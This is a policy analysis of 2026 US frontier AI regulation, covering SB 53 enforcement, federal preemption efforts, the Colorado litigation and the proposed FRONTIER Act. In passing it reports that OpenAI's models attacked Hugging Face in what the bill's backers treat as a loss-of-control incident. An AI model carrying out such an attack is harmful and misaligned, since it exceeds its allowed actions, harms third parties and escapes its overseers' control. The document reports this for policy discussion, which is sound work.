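The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The group alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own safety framework required, Fortune (2026) reported in February. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. For models at that level, the framework calls for protections against behaviour such as deception and sabotage.

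OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the protections were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. But OpenAI also told Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

This dispute is probably the best evidence that SB 53 has changed something. Since the start of 2026, a developer that ignores its own safety framework may be breaking the law as well as a promise, so a vague sentence in the framework can become a legal problem. But the dispute is about the meaning of a document that OpenAI wrote and can rewrite. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law as requiring developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

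The Midas Project could not sue OpenAI for penalties, because only the attorney general can. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", and no public case appears to have followed.

Meanwhile, KQED reported in July that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. SB 53 permits this as long as the developer publishes the change and gives a reason. By making such commitments enforceable, the law may even give developers a motive to promise less, although competition between them could explain the changes just as well.

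The Hugging Face attack led Attorney General Rob Bonta to announce a more serious investigation. At a conference on 30 September, Bonta said the office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Bonta called the matter "a top priority".

OpenAI could have broken SB 53 even though it did not have to report the attack. A large developer must follow its own framework, which has to cover the risks of using models internally. If OpenAI monitored its internal tests less closely than it promised in its framework, Bonta might have a case. It is not publicly known whether the investigation covers this.

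States without a frontier AI law also took an interest in the attack. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter about it. Members of Congress also demanded records from the company, but Mission Local reported that they had little success.

### Pauses that OpenAI chose

OpenAI slowed some of its work in the summer of 2026. The Next Web reported that the company stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run of this training on hold for longer. It also paused some internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model, after deciding that Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

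Neither account of these pauses gives a state law as the reason. SB 53 might still have played a small part. If OpenAI's framework requires tighter security for a model as capable as Astra, continuing without it would have risked a fine as well as bad publicity. But the largest fine for one violation is $1 million, far less than the cost of delaying a big training run. Embarrassment over the attack and fear of another seem more likely motives.

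The attack therefore seems to have delayed OpenAI more than SB 53 has. This weakens the usual argument that safety rules slow developers down, because a rule that prevented the attack might have saved OpenAI time.

Some companies may also be unwilling to pause voluntarily. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down. The employee asked about Elon Musk's AI company, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" A legal requirement to pause could cover companies that would not do so by choice, but no state has one yet.

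There is no sign that SB 53 itself delayed a release, which is unsurprising because developers do not need the state's approval.

### What do state rules cost?

Opponents of state AI laws often argue that the laws will cost the country a great deal and help China catch up. S&P Global (2025), citing the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), reported a prominent estimate that a ten-year pause on state and local AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035.

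CCIA is a trade association that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive noted. It produced the estimate itself and published it while Congress was considering a bill to override state AI laws. This is a good reason to check how CCIA reached the number, though it could still be right.

Most of the saving estimated in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* is extra tax revenue from an economy that AI has made more productive. This revenue accounts for about $561 billion, or 94% of the total, and only $39 billion comes from cheaper government purchasing. Federal taxes take in roughly 17% of national output, so raising that much revenue would take about $3.3 trillion of extra output over the decade, or a little under 1% of everything the country is likely to produce. The estimate thus assumes that state AI rules would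 make the US economy almost 1% smaller.

Another CCIA analysis of the same policy, by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, put the benefit much lower, at up to $269 billion, with $65 billion from purchasing and up to $204 billion from taxes. The tax figures in the two estimates differ by a factor of nearly three. Both estimates depend on how much state rules would slow the spread of AI, and in 2025 few of those rules had been in force long enough for anyone to measure their effect.

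Even if the $600 billion figure were right, it would be weak evidence about SB 53's effects. CCIA is concerned that strict or inconsistent state rules will slow businesses' adoption of AI, but the frontier laws apply to the few companies that train the largest models. A bank or hospital that buys access to one of those models has no duties under these laws.

The US Chamber of Commerce's figures have a similar problem. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, cites a projection that a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems would eliminate 40,000 jobs in the state and reduce its output by $7 billion. The law had not yet taken effect when the projection was made. Its requirements for companies are very different from SB 53's, so the projection cannot be used to estimate SB 53's economic effects.

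Crenshaw also points out that state legislators introduced over 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025, creating what opponents call a "patchwork". But most bills never become law, and *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) disputes that description of state policy. The three frontier laws are too similar to be a good example of a patchwork.

The cost of complying with SB 53 is probably modest for the largest companies, because they were already publishing much of what it requires. Even if a developer needed 50 full-time staff at $500,000 each, which is a generous estimate, the work would cost $25 million a year. That would be a painful 5% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but a tiny fraction of what OpenAI or Google spends on computing power.

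SB 53 would help China only if it delayed American developers or took a noticeable share of their resources, and there is no evidence of either. But even a short delay could matter. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has said that open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. A state that delayed every American release by three months could eliminate much of that lead.

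The November recommendations might slow developers, because independent testing at every stage of a model's development could take days or months, depending on who does it and what they must check. The argument about China is therefore much stronger against what California may pass in 2027 than against the law it has now. Newsom has urged Congress to adopt the state's framework nationally. That would stop developers in other states from gaining an advantage, but it would not bind developers in China that sell nothing in the United States.

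### Was SB 53 supposed to slow anything down?

Defenders of SB 53 reply that its purpose is to produce evidence. The fullest statement of this view is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early but leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having developers, who hold most of the expertise, disclose how they manage risk, while public bodies check their claims. Brookings, another think tank, also says California chose disclosure over restrictions on what models can do.

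If that is the purpose, the lack of delays does not count against the law. A fairer test is whether SB 53 has produced useful evidence, and so far its record is mixed at best. The law made developers' safety frameworks and model reports public, which gave the Midas Project something to check. But the year's most informative safety failure became public because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI chose to explain it. Seven months in, the chair of the responsible legislative committee could not tell whether developers were complying.

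Under SB 53, large developers send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of internal model use, so the law may be informing officials in ways that outsiders cannot see. Arnold and Llerena are not very hopeful about this, because the law sets no minimum standards for the assessments and a developer that assesses less has less to disclose. They also point out that some state laws restrict what officials can share, even though the federal government would often be better placed to act on the information.

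Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to do more. They want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, become better able to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The contributors know the field well but are hardly detached from it. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

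Support from the American Enterprise Institute is therefore more telling, because the think tank usually favours free markets and light regulation. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. If the frontier laws were badly holding back American developers, one would expect the institute to be among those saying so.

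Bailey and the Carnegie writers agree on transparency, but for somewhat different reasons. The Carnegie writers argue that governments don't yet know enough, which supports stricter rules once they have more evidence. The summer's break-ins supplied some of that evidence, though it did not come through SB 53. Bailey's concern about speed would remain no matter how much officials learned. It applies directly to the November recommendations, under which California would have to write safety standards for AI companies and keep revising them as the models changed.

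## Can the president override state AI laws without Congress?

The president cannot cancel a state law by signing an order. President Trump has instead told federal agencies to sue states over their AI laws, threaten to withhold their broadband money and look for federal rules that might displace those laws. By early December 2026, no court had ruled against a state AI law as a result of this campaign, and no state appears to have lost money over one. But Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while facing two legal challenges, one from the Justice Department.

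### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order says that 50 sets of state AI rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some state laws make developers build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate beyond the state's borders.

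An executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials. It does not bind states or AI companies, and it cannot give an agency powers that Congress has not given it. This one set a series of deadlines:

| Task | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department creates an AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | No list known |
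| Commerce Department sets conditions on leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Delayed; no AI condition known |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; not final by late November |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Not due until Commerce publishes the list |

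Commerce's missing list has held up much of the rest of the order. The broadband conditions were supposed to penalise the states on the list, and the FCC's deadline runs from its publication. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted in June that only the Justice Department had met its deadline, and there is no sign that Commerce has published the list since. The delay may be political, because a list that applied the order's test evenly might have to name Utah or Texas, which are run by Republicans and have their own AI laws.

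The order exempts some state laws, including those on child safety and a state's own use of AI, but only from the bill it directs White House advisers to draft for Congress. The exemptions do not stop the task force from suing over those laws.

### Lawsuits over interstate commerce

The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, a law firm's analysis, notes that creating it did not change anyone's legal duties. The firm expected the Commerce Department to refer a law first, after which the Justice Department would have to sue. The order does not require a referral, and the Justice Department has since gone to court without one.

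The first legal theory the order suggests is that some state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have inferred that states may not interfere too much with that trade even where Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Someone might use it against SB 53, because the law requires a developer in Seattle that sells to Californians to publish a safety framework covering work its staff do in Seattle.

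The Supreme Court made this argument much harder to make in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens. Californians eat a lot of pork but produce very little, so nearly all the cost of changing the pens fell on farmers in other states. The farmers argued that a state may not pass laws that in practice control how people do business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected such a general rule, and five voted to dismiss the case.

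The doctrine remains strongest against states that favour their own businesses over outsiders. SB 53 does not do this, since it applies the same rules to every developer and most of the companies that bear its costs are Californian.

A developer could still argue that the law burdens interstate trade far more than it benefits California. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to weigh such claims, and four of them would have let the farmers try to prove theirs. AI companies have a better case than the farmers in one respect, because training a separate model for California is harder than keeping two kinds of pork apart. But they would have to show a substantial burden, and SB 53 seems to cost large developers little.

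The order also suggests arguing that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws. This argument requires a federal rule that conflicts with the state law. Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier models, so there is very little federal law for the California, New York and Illinois laws to conflict with.

### Compelled speech

The order directs the Commerce Department to look in particular for laws that violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by making developers disclose information. This is a more serious threat to the three frontier laws, because they mostly require developers to publish and report information.

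The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Since a 1985 Supreme Court decision, however, governments have had more room to make businesses disclose information about what they sell if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial." In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against parts of a state law that made social media platforms report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this probably forced companies to give opinions on contested political questions.

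A developer could say the same about SB 53, since experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. California could reply that it asks companies to describe their own safety procedures and test results and does not tell them what to conclude. California probably has the better argument on incident reports and plain facts such as a model's release date. The required summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more vulnerable because they involve more judgment. If a court struck those down, the public would lose one of the more informative parts of the law.

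### How Colorado's law shrank

The federal government has not used either theory against a frontier AI law. Its only known court case under the order is about a law on discrimination.

Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It required companies that develop AI systems, and those that use them for important decisions such as hiring and lending, to take care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Artificial Intelligence* chapter defined this as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" based on race, sex, age and other characteristics. Because of the word "impact", a company could be responsible for a system that put one group at a disadvantage even if nobody had meant it to.

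Governor Jared Polis publicly expressed reservations when he signed Colorado's AI Act, and he asked legislators to improve it. In 2025 they postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. That December, Trump's order cited the Act as a law that might "force AI models to produce false results". It was the only state AI law that the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

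Events then moved quickly:

- **9 April 2026.** Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court. It asked a judge to block the Act before it took effect, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* recounts.
- **24 April.** The Justice Department joined the case with a complaint of its own.
- **14 May.** Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, before any court had ruled on either complaint.

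The Justice Department argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, rather than relying on interstate commerce or free speech. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, the department said the Act pushed developers to discriminate by race and sex to even out results between groups, and also let them discriminate to promote diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

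The replacement is much weaker. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) calls it a "lighter disclosure-focused framework". It mainly requires companies to tell people when they use AI in important decisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington privacy group, complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

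Colorado might well have weakened the Act even without the lawsuit or the Justice Department's involvement in it. Governor Polis had wanted changes for two years, businesses had lobbied for them, and Proskauer noted that efforts to amend or delay the Act were already under way. The department joined the case only 20 days before Polis signed the replacement.

Still, the case shows that a legal threat can work without a court victory. The state would have had to spend money defending a law that many of its own politicians disliked, and companies could not know whether a judge would block it days before it took effect. Legislators who wanted a weaker law could present one as a way to avoid that expense and uncertainty. The federal government got much of what it wanted without risking a defeat that other states could cite.

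The same approach would probably work less well on California, because Newsom and the legislature want to strengthen SB 53 rather than weaken it. The Justice Department would also need a new legal argument to sue, because none of the three frontier laws requires developers to even out results between racial groups or between men and women.

### Broadband money

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program pays states to bring fast internet to places that lack it. Congress gave it about $42 billion in 2021. The Trump administration then made states choose cheaper construction plans, so about $21 billion was left over. The order directs the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for these "non-deployment funds", though only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

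That extent may be small. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, but said such conditions must be clear, must relate to the purpose of the money, and must not coerce the states. The conditions must also rest on the authority of Congress, which controls federal spending. The statute that created BEAD has no condition about AI laws, and rules on how OpenAI reports a safety incident have little to do with laying cable in rural counties. To try to establish a connection, the order requires Commerce to explain how a patchwork of AI rules threatens broadband projects.

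States would have more trouble showing compulsion. The Court found compulsion in 2012, when Congress threatened to take away all of a state's funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, which was often more than a tenth of the state's budget. California's original BEAD allocation was about $1.9 billion, and in November 2026 it accepted $1.4 billion for construction. The rest, perhaps $500 million, is tiny compared with the state's budget of over $300 billion. The threat of losing it is probably too small to count as compulsion, and is unlikely to make California give up SB 53. A small rural state that has just begun to consider an AI bill might take the threat more seriously.

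Every state has had to wait for the leftover money, whether or not it has an AI law. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, missed its March deadline, saying it needed time to review comments. In June its head promised guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September NTIA released some of the money for more construction but said further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). At the end of that month, states still did not know how they could use the rest (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

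A separate dispute over California's construction money suggests what might happen with an AI condition. Consumer advocates and telecoms lawyers urged the state to refuse the $1.4 billion because they feared the conditions would in effect cancel its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some websites over others. Neenan (2026) reports in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that California took the money and said it still wanted to enforce the law. It could try the same with SB 53, but a court might eventually make it choose between the money and the law.

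The order also contains a second, less noticed funding threat. It directs every federal agency to consider whether it can attach AI conditions to its discretionary grants, which give officials some choice over who gets the money. A state that already had an AI law could receive a grant if it agreed not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. These grants could involve far more money than BEAD, though an agency would again need authority from Congress to impose the condition. No state appears to have signed such an agreement.

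### Can the FCC write a national standard?

The order calls on the FCC, which regulates telephone, broadcasting and other communications networks, to consider a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. On paper, this is the order's most direct threat to the frontier laws, because those laws mostly require reporting and disclosure.

The FCC would need authority from Congress to issue such a standard. In 1986, the Supreme Court ruled against the FCC and said that an agency without such authority "literally has no power to act". The FCC's powers cover communication by wire and radio. AI companies use those networks to reach their customers, but so do banks, and that doesn't allow the FCC to regulate lending.

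The FCC has lost similar cases more recently. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* reports that in 2016 an appeals court overturned the FCC's attempt to preempt state limits on city-owned broadband networks. In 2019 another appeals court stopped the agency from imposing a blanket ban on state net neutrality laws, even though those laws govern internet service itself. A rule on how developers assess the risk of biological weapons would be much further from the FCC's usual work.

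Even some supporters of preemption doubt that the FCC can provide it. TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that considers some state AI laws "potentially destructive", told the White House that courts would not uphold an FCC attempt to preempt state AI laws that don't directly affect communications networks. It argued that preemption "must come from Congress, not the FCC".

### The FTC's theory of deception

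The FTC has gone further than the FCC. It enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

The FTC argues that AI companies lead customers to believe their systems are designed to give the most accurate and useful answers they can. A company that secretly steers a system towards some other goal, such as an ideological one, would therefore be deceiving its customers. If a state law requires that steering, the FTC contends, it conflicts with Section 5, and the federal law prevails. The FTC named Colorado's AI Act as its example of a state law that must give way wherever it conflicts with federal rules.

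Colorado had repealed the ban on algorithmic discrimination by then. But according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC thinks the new law raises similar concerns, because developers might still be liable when customers use their products in discriminatory ways.

In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It mainly objected that an agency cannot preempt state law with a policy statement, and that the FTC was trying to get around Congress, which had declined to block state AI laws. EPIC also argued that obeying a state law does not deceive anyone, because reasonable consumers expect companies to follow the law and not to discriminate against them. It pointed out that the FTC had itself used Section 5 against biased AI. In a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the agency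 found that a facial recognition system had caused substantial harm, especially to women and to Black, Asian and Latino customers.

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) made similar points on behalf of 21 attorneys general, including those of California, New York, Illinois and Colorado. They noted that the FTC concedes in its proposal that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law.

EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot override a state law by itself, because it only announces how an agency reads a statute. But a state law that actually forced companies to deceive people might conflict with Section 5 whatever the FTC said about it. A court could then refuse to enforce that law, but the FTC has trouble finding a law that does this.

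Suppose a state made developers adjust a hiring tool to reject fewer older applicants. Under the FTC's theory, an employer who bought the tool without knowing about the adjustment would have been deceived. But the FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by telling customers clearly what its system aims to do. The developer could therefore obey both the state law and Section 5 by putting a prominent notice on the product, so the two laws would not conflict. The FTC could reply that the state law still obstructs the purpose of Section 5 because such adjustments are hard to explain fully, but this is a weaker argument.

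The disclosures could also raise constitutional problems. The order is directed against states that compel AI developers to speak, yet under the FTC's theory a developer might have to keep telling users what its model is designed to do, in terms that satisfy the government. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that this is compelled speech. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and two other organisations argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting the FTC decide which AI answers are accurate enough.

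SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would probably survive even if the FTC adopted its statement and every court accepted it, because they do not dictate a model's output.

### What has happened to the frontier laws

The federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. It could have, since SB 53 is already in force and, in the Colorado case, the Justice Department challenged a law before it took effect. Its lawyers may think they would lose, or the administration may prefer to wait for Congress. A lawsuit could still come after the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

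The order has not stopped states from legislating. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later in the month Trump issued the order, and Illinois passed the strictest of the three frontier laws seven months later. EPIC reported in July 2026 that more than half the states had enacted some kind of AI law, although many of those laws predate the order. It also counted around 1,400 AI bills introduced in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 1,200 in all of 2025.

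These totals are a poor measure of how strict the bills were. EPIC found that most dealt with narrow uses of AI, such as deepfakes, and that more than 80% did not pass. Some legislators may have dropped or softened a bill because they feared a lawsuit or the loss of federal money, but nobody seems to have counted how many did.

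## Will Congress replace the state laws, and with what?

Members of Congress have tried since 2025 to replace state AI laws, but none of their proposals has passed. The early proposals would have blocked state rules and put almost nothing in their place. The latest, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would limit what states can require of AI developers. It would also let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, which no official can do under the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois. Congress could therefore take power from the states and still give the government a stronger way to slow AI than state laws do.

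### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing rules that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to adopt. Developers would have had no new federal duties in exchange.

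In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices. Blackburn soon decided that it did not adequately protect laws like Tennessee's, which protects musicians from AI imitations. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed, so the margin overstates the opposition.

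Trump revived the idea in November 2025, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members of both parties objected to blocking state laws without a federal standard to replace them, and the leaders dropped the plan in early December. Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws days later.

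Sen. Marsha Blackburn then proposed her own preemption bill. Her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised "one rulebook" that would protect children and creators, and contrasted this with "AI amnesty". Some of the moratorium's opponents were evidently willing to override state laws if they got enough in return.

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The framework was only a set of recommendations, and Republicans could not enact them without Democrats because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, concluded that preempting state laws would take a bipartisan compromise.

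### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first such compromise, a draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that she joined because of Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

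The 269-page draft covered subjects ranging from school lessons to layoffs. It copied much of what state laws require of frontier developers, including published safety frameworks and incident reports. It also required the largest developers to hire federally licensed auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would have run the system, and its authorised budget would have risen from $15 million to $100 million a year.

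In exchange, for three years states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave the state frontier laws in place, but FPF expected it to affect those laws most. FPF's reading fits the wording better, because the frontier laws regulate how companies develop models.

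House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An AI safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

The most careful criticism came from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who liked most of the federal rules. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI but "net-negative as written". Bullock thinks the federal government can do things that states cannot. For example, xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a very thin safety framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department could have set minimum standards and policed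 the auditors. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, which may reward the auditors who cause the least trouble.

Bullock objected to how much state law the draft might override. No earlier statute had used the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", and he expected courts to look at what a state law does rather than how it is worded. The Supreme Court took that approach when it struck down a California ban on selling certain meat, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. By the same logic, the draft might have overridden a child safety law for chatbots if companies could obey the law only by retraining their models.

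Bullock worried even more about losing the laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so a three-year bar could have left the country with rules written for the models of 2026. California's proposals of November 2026 have since strengthened this argument, because they would go far beyond the draft's transparency rules.

But Bullock also thought rejecting the draft outright was a mistake. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The government had improvised a way to stop a model, using powers Congress designed for other purposes and without a fair process for the company. Bullock wanted Congress to replace this with proper rules, and to override state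 laws only on the subjects those rules covered.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks reworking the parts of the draft about the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases. They introduced the result on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The bill had three sponsors from each party.

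The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' threshold of 10^26 computing operations, but it sorts developers by what they spend as well as by what they earn. Both amounts are totals for the previous three years.

| Developer | Size test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a frontier model | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
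| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, registration, annual audit, summaries of internal-use risks |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The spending test partly fixes a problem with the state laws, which impose only light duties on a start-up that has raised billions but sells little. A company that had spent $4 billion and earned $60 million over three years would be a large developer under the bill, but not under California's law. A company with no revenue would still escape the heavier duties.

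A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. No state sets such requirements. Large developers would have to follow their frameworks, as they must under the state laws, but they could no longer satisfy the law with an almost empty one.

The bill would also require more incident reports. Unlike the state laws, it counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face, although the bill does not define "loss of control". Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

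Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. A developer that went 100 days without a required framework could owe $100 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

### Licensed verifiers

Very large developers, presumably including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, would each have to hire an "independent verification organization". Illinois's auditors check only compliance, but these verifiers would also judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks.

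A verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough. If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this the bill's main strength. Verifiers could change their methods as AI changes, whereas Congress would have to amend any technical standards it wrote into law.

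This flexibility depends on verifiers being willing to displease the companies that hire them. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence of a verifier that approved unsafe models. But the bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Bullock had said that only the fear of being sued was likely to discourage Illinois companies from hiring a lenient auditor. Under the bill, verifiers' strictness would depend largely on how closely the Under Secretary watched them.

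The bill also does not clearly require a developer to do what its verifier recommends. The developer must say what it plans to do and send the Under Secretary the verifier's opinion of that plan. The Under Secretary might be able to make the recommendations binding through regulations. Otherwise, the government could force a change only by enforcing the framework rules or by showing that the danger was imminent.

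The first of these assessments might come 18 months or more after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first licence to hire a verifier.

### The power to suspend a model

The bill's strongest provision lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the main catastrophic-risk provisions that Bullock found in the June draft included this power.

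The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which could last up to 45 days and would require only a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, with new findings each time.

Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March.

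- **By 11 March.** The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order.
- **By 10 April.** The Secretary must decide the case if the developer applied on the last possible day.
- **15 April.** The provisional order expires unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. If so, the developer can now challenge the order in a federal court in Washington.
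- **14 July.** A final order issued on 15 April expires unless the Secretary renews it.

The model could thus be out of use for four and a half months before the first renewal. Until there was a final order, courts could review the suspension only on constitutional grounds. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

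An order would also cover modified versions of the model, and later models the developer had trained largely on its outputs. It would be less effective against a model whose weights were already public, because it would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with the developer, but not a stranger who had downloaded a copy.

None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable power, and even the vetoed SB 1047 would have made California's attorney general persuade a judge first. California agencies recommended a shutdown power in November 2026 that might match the federal one, but it is still a proposal.

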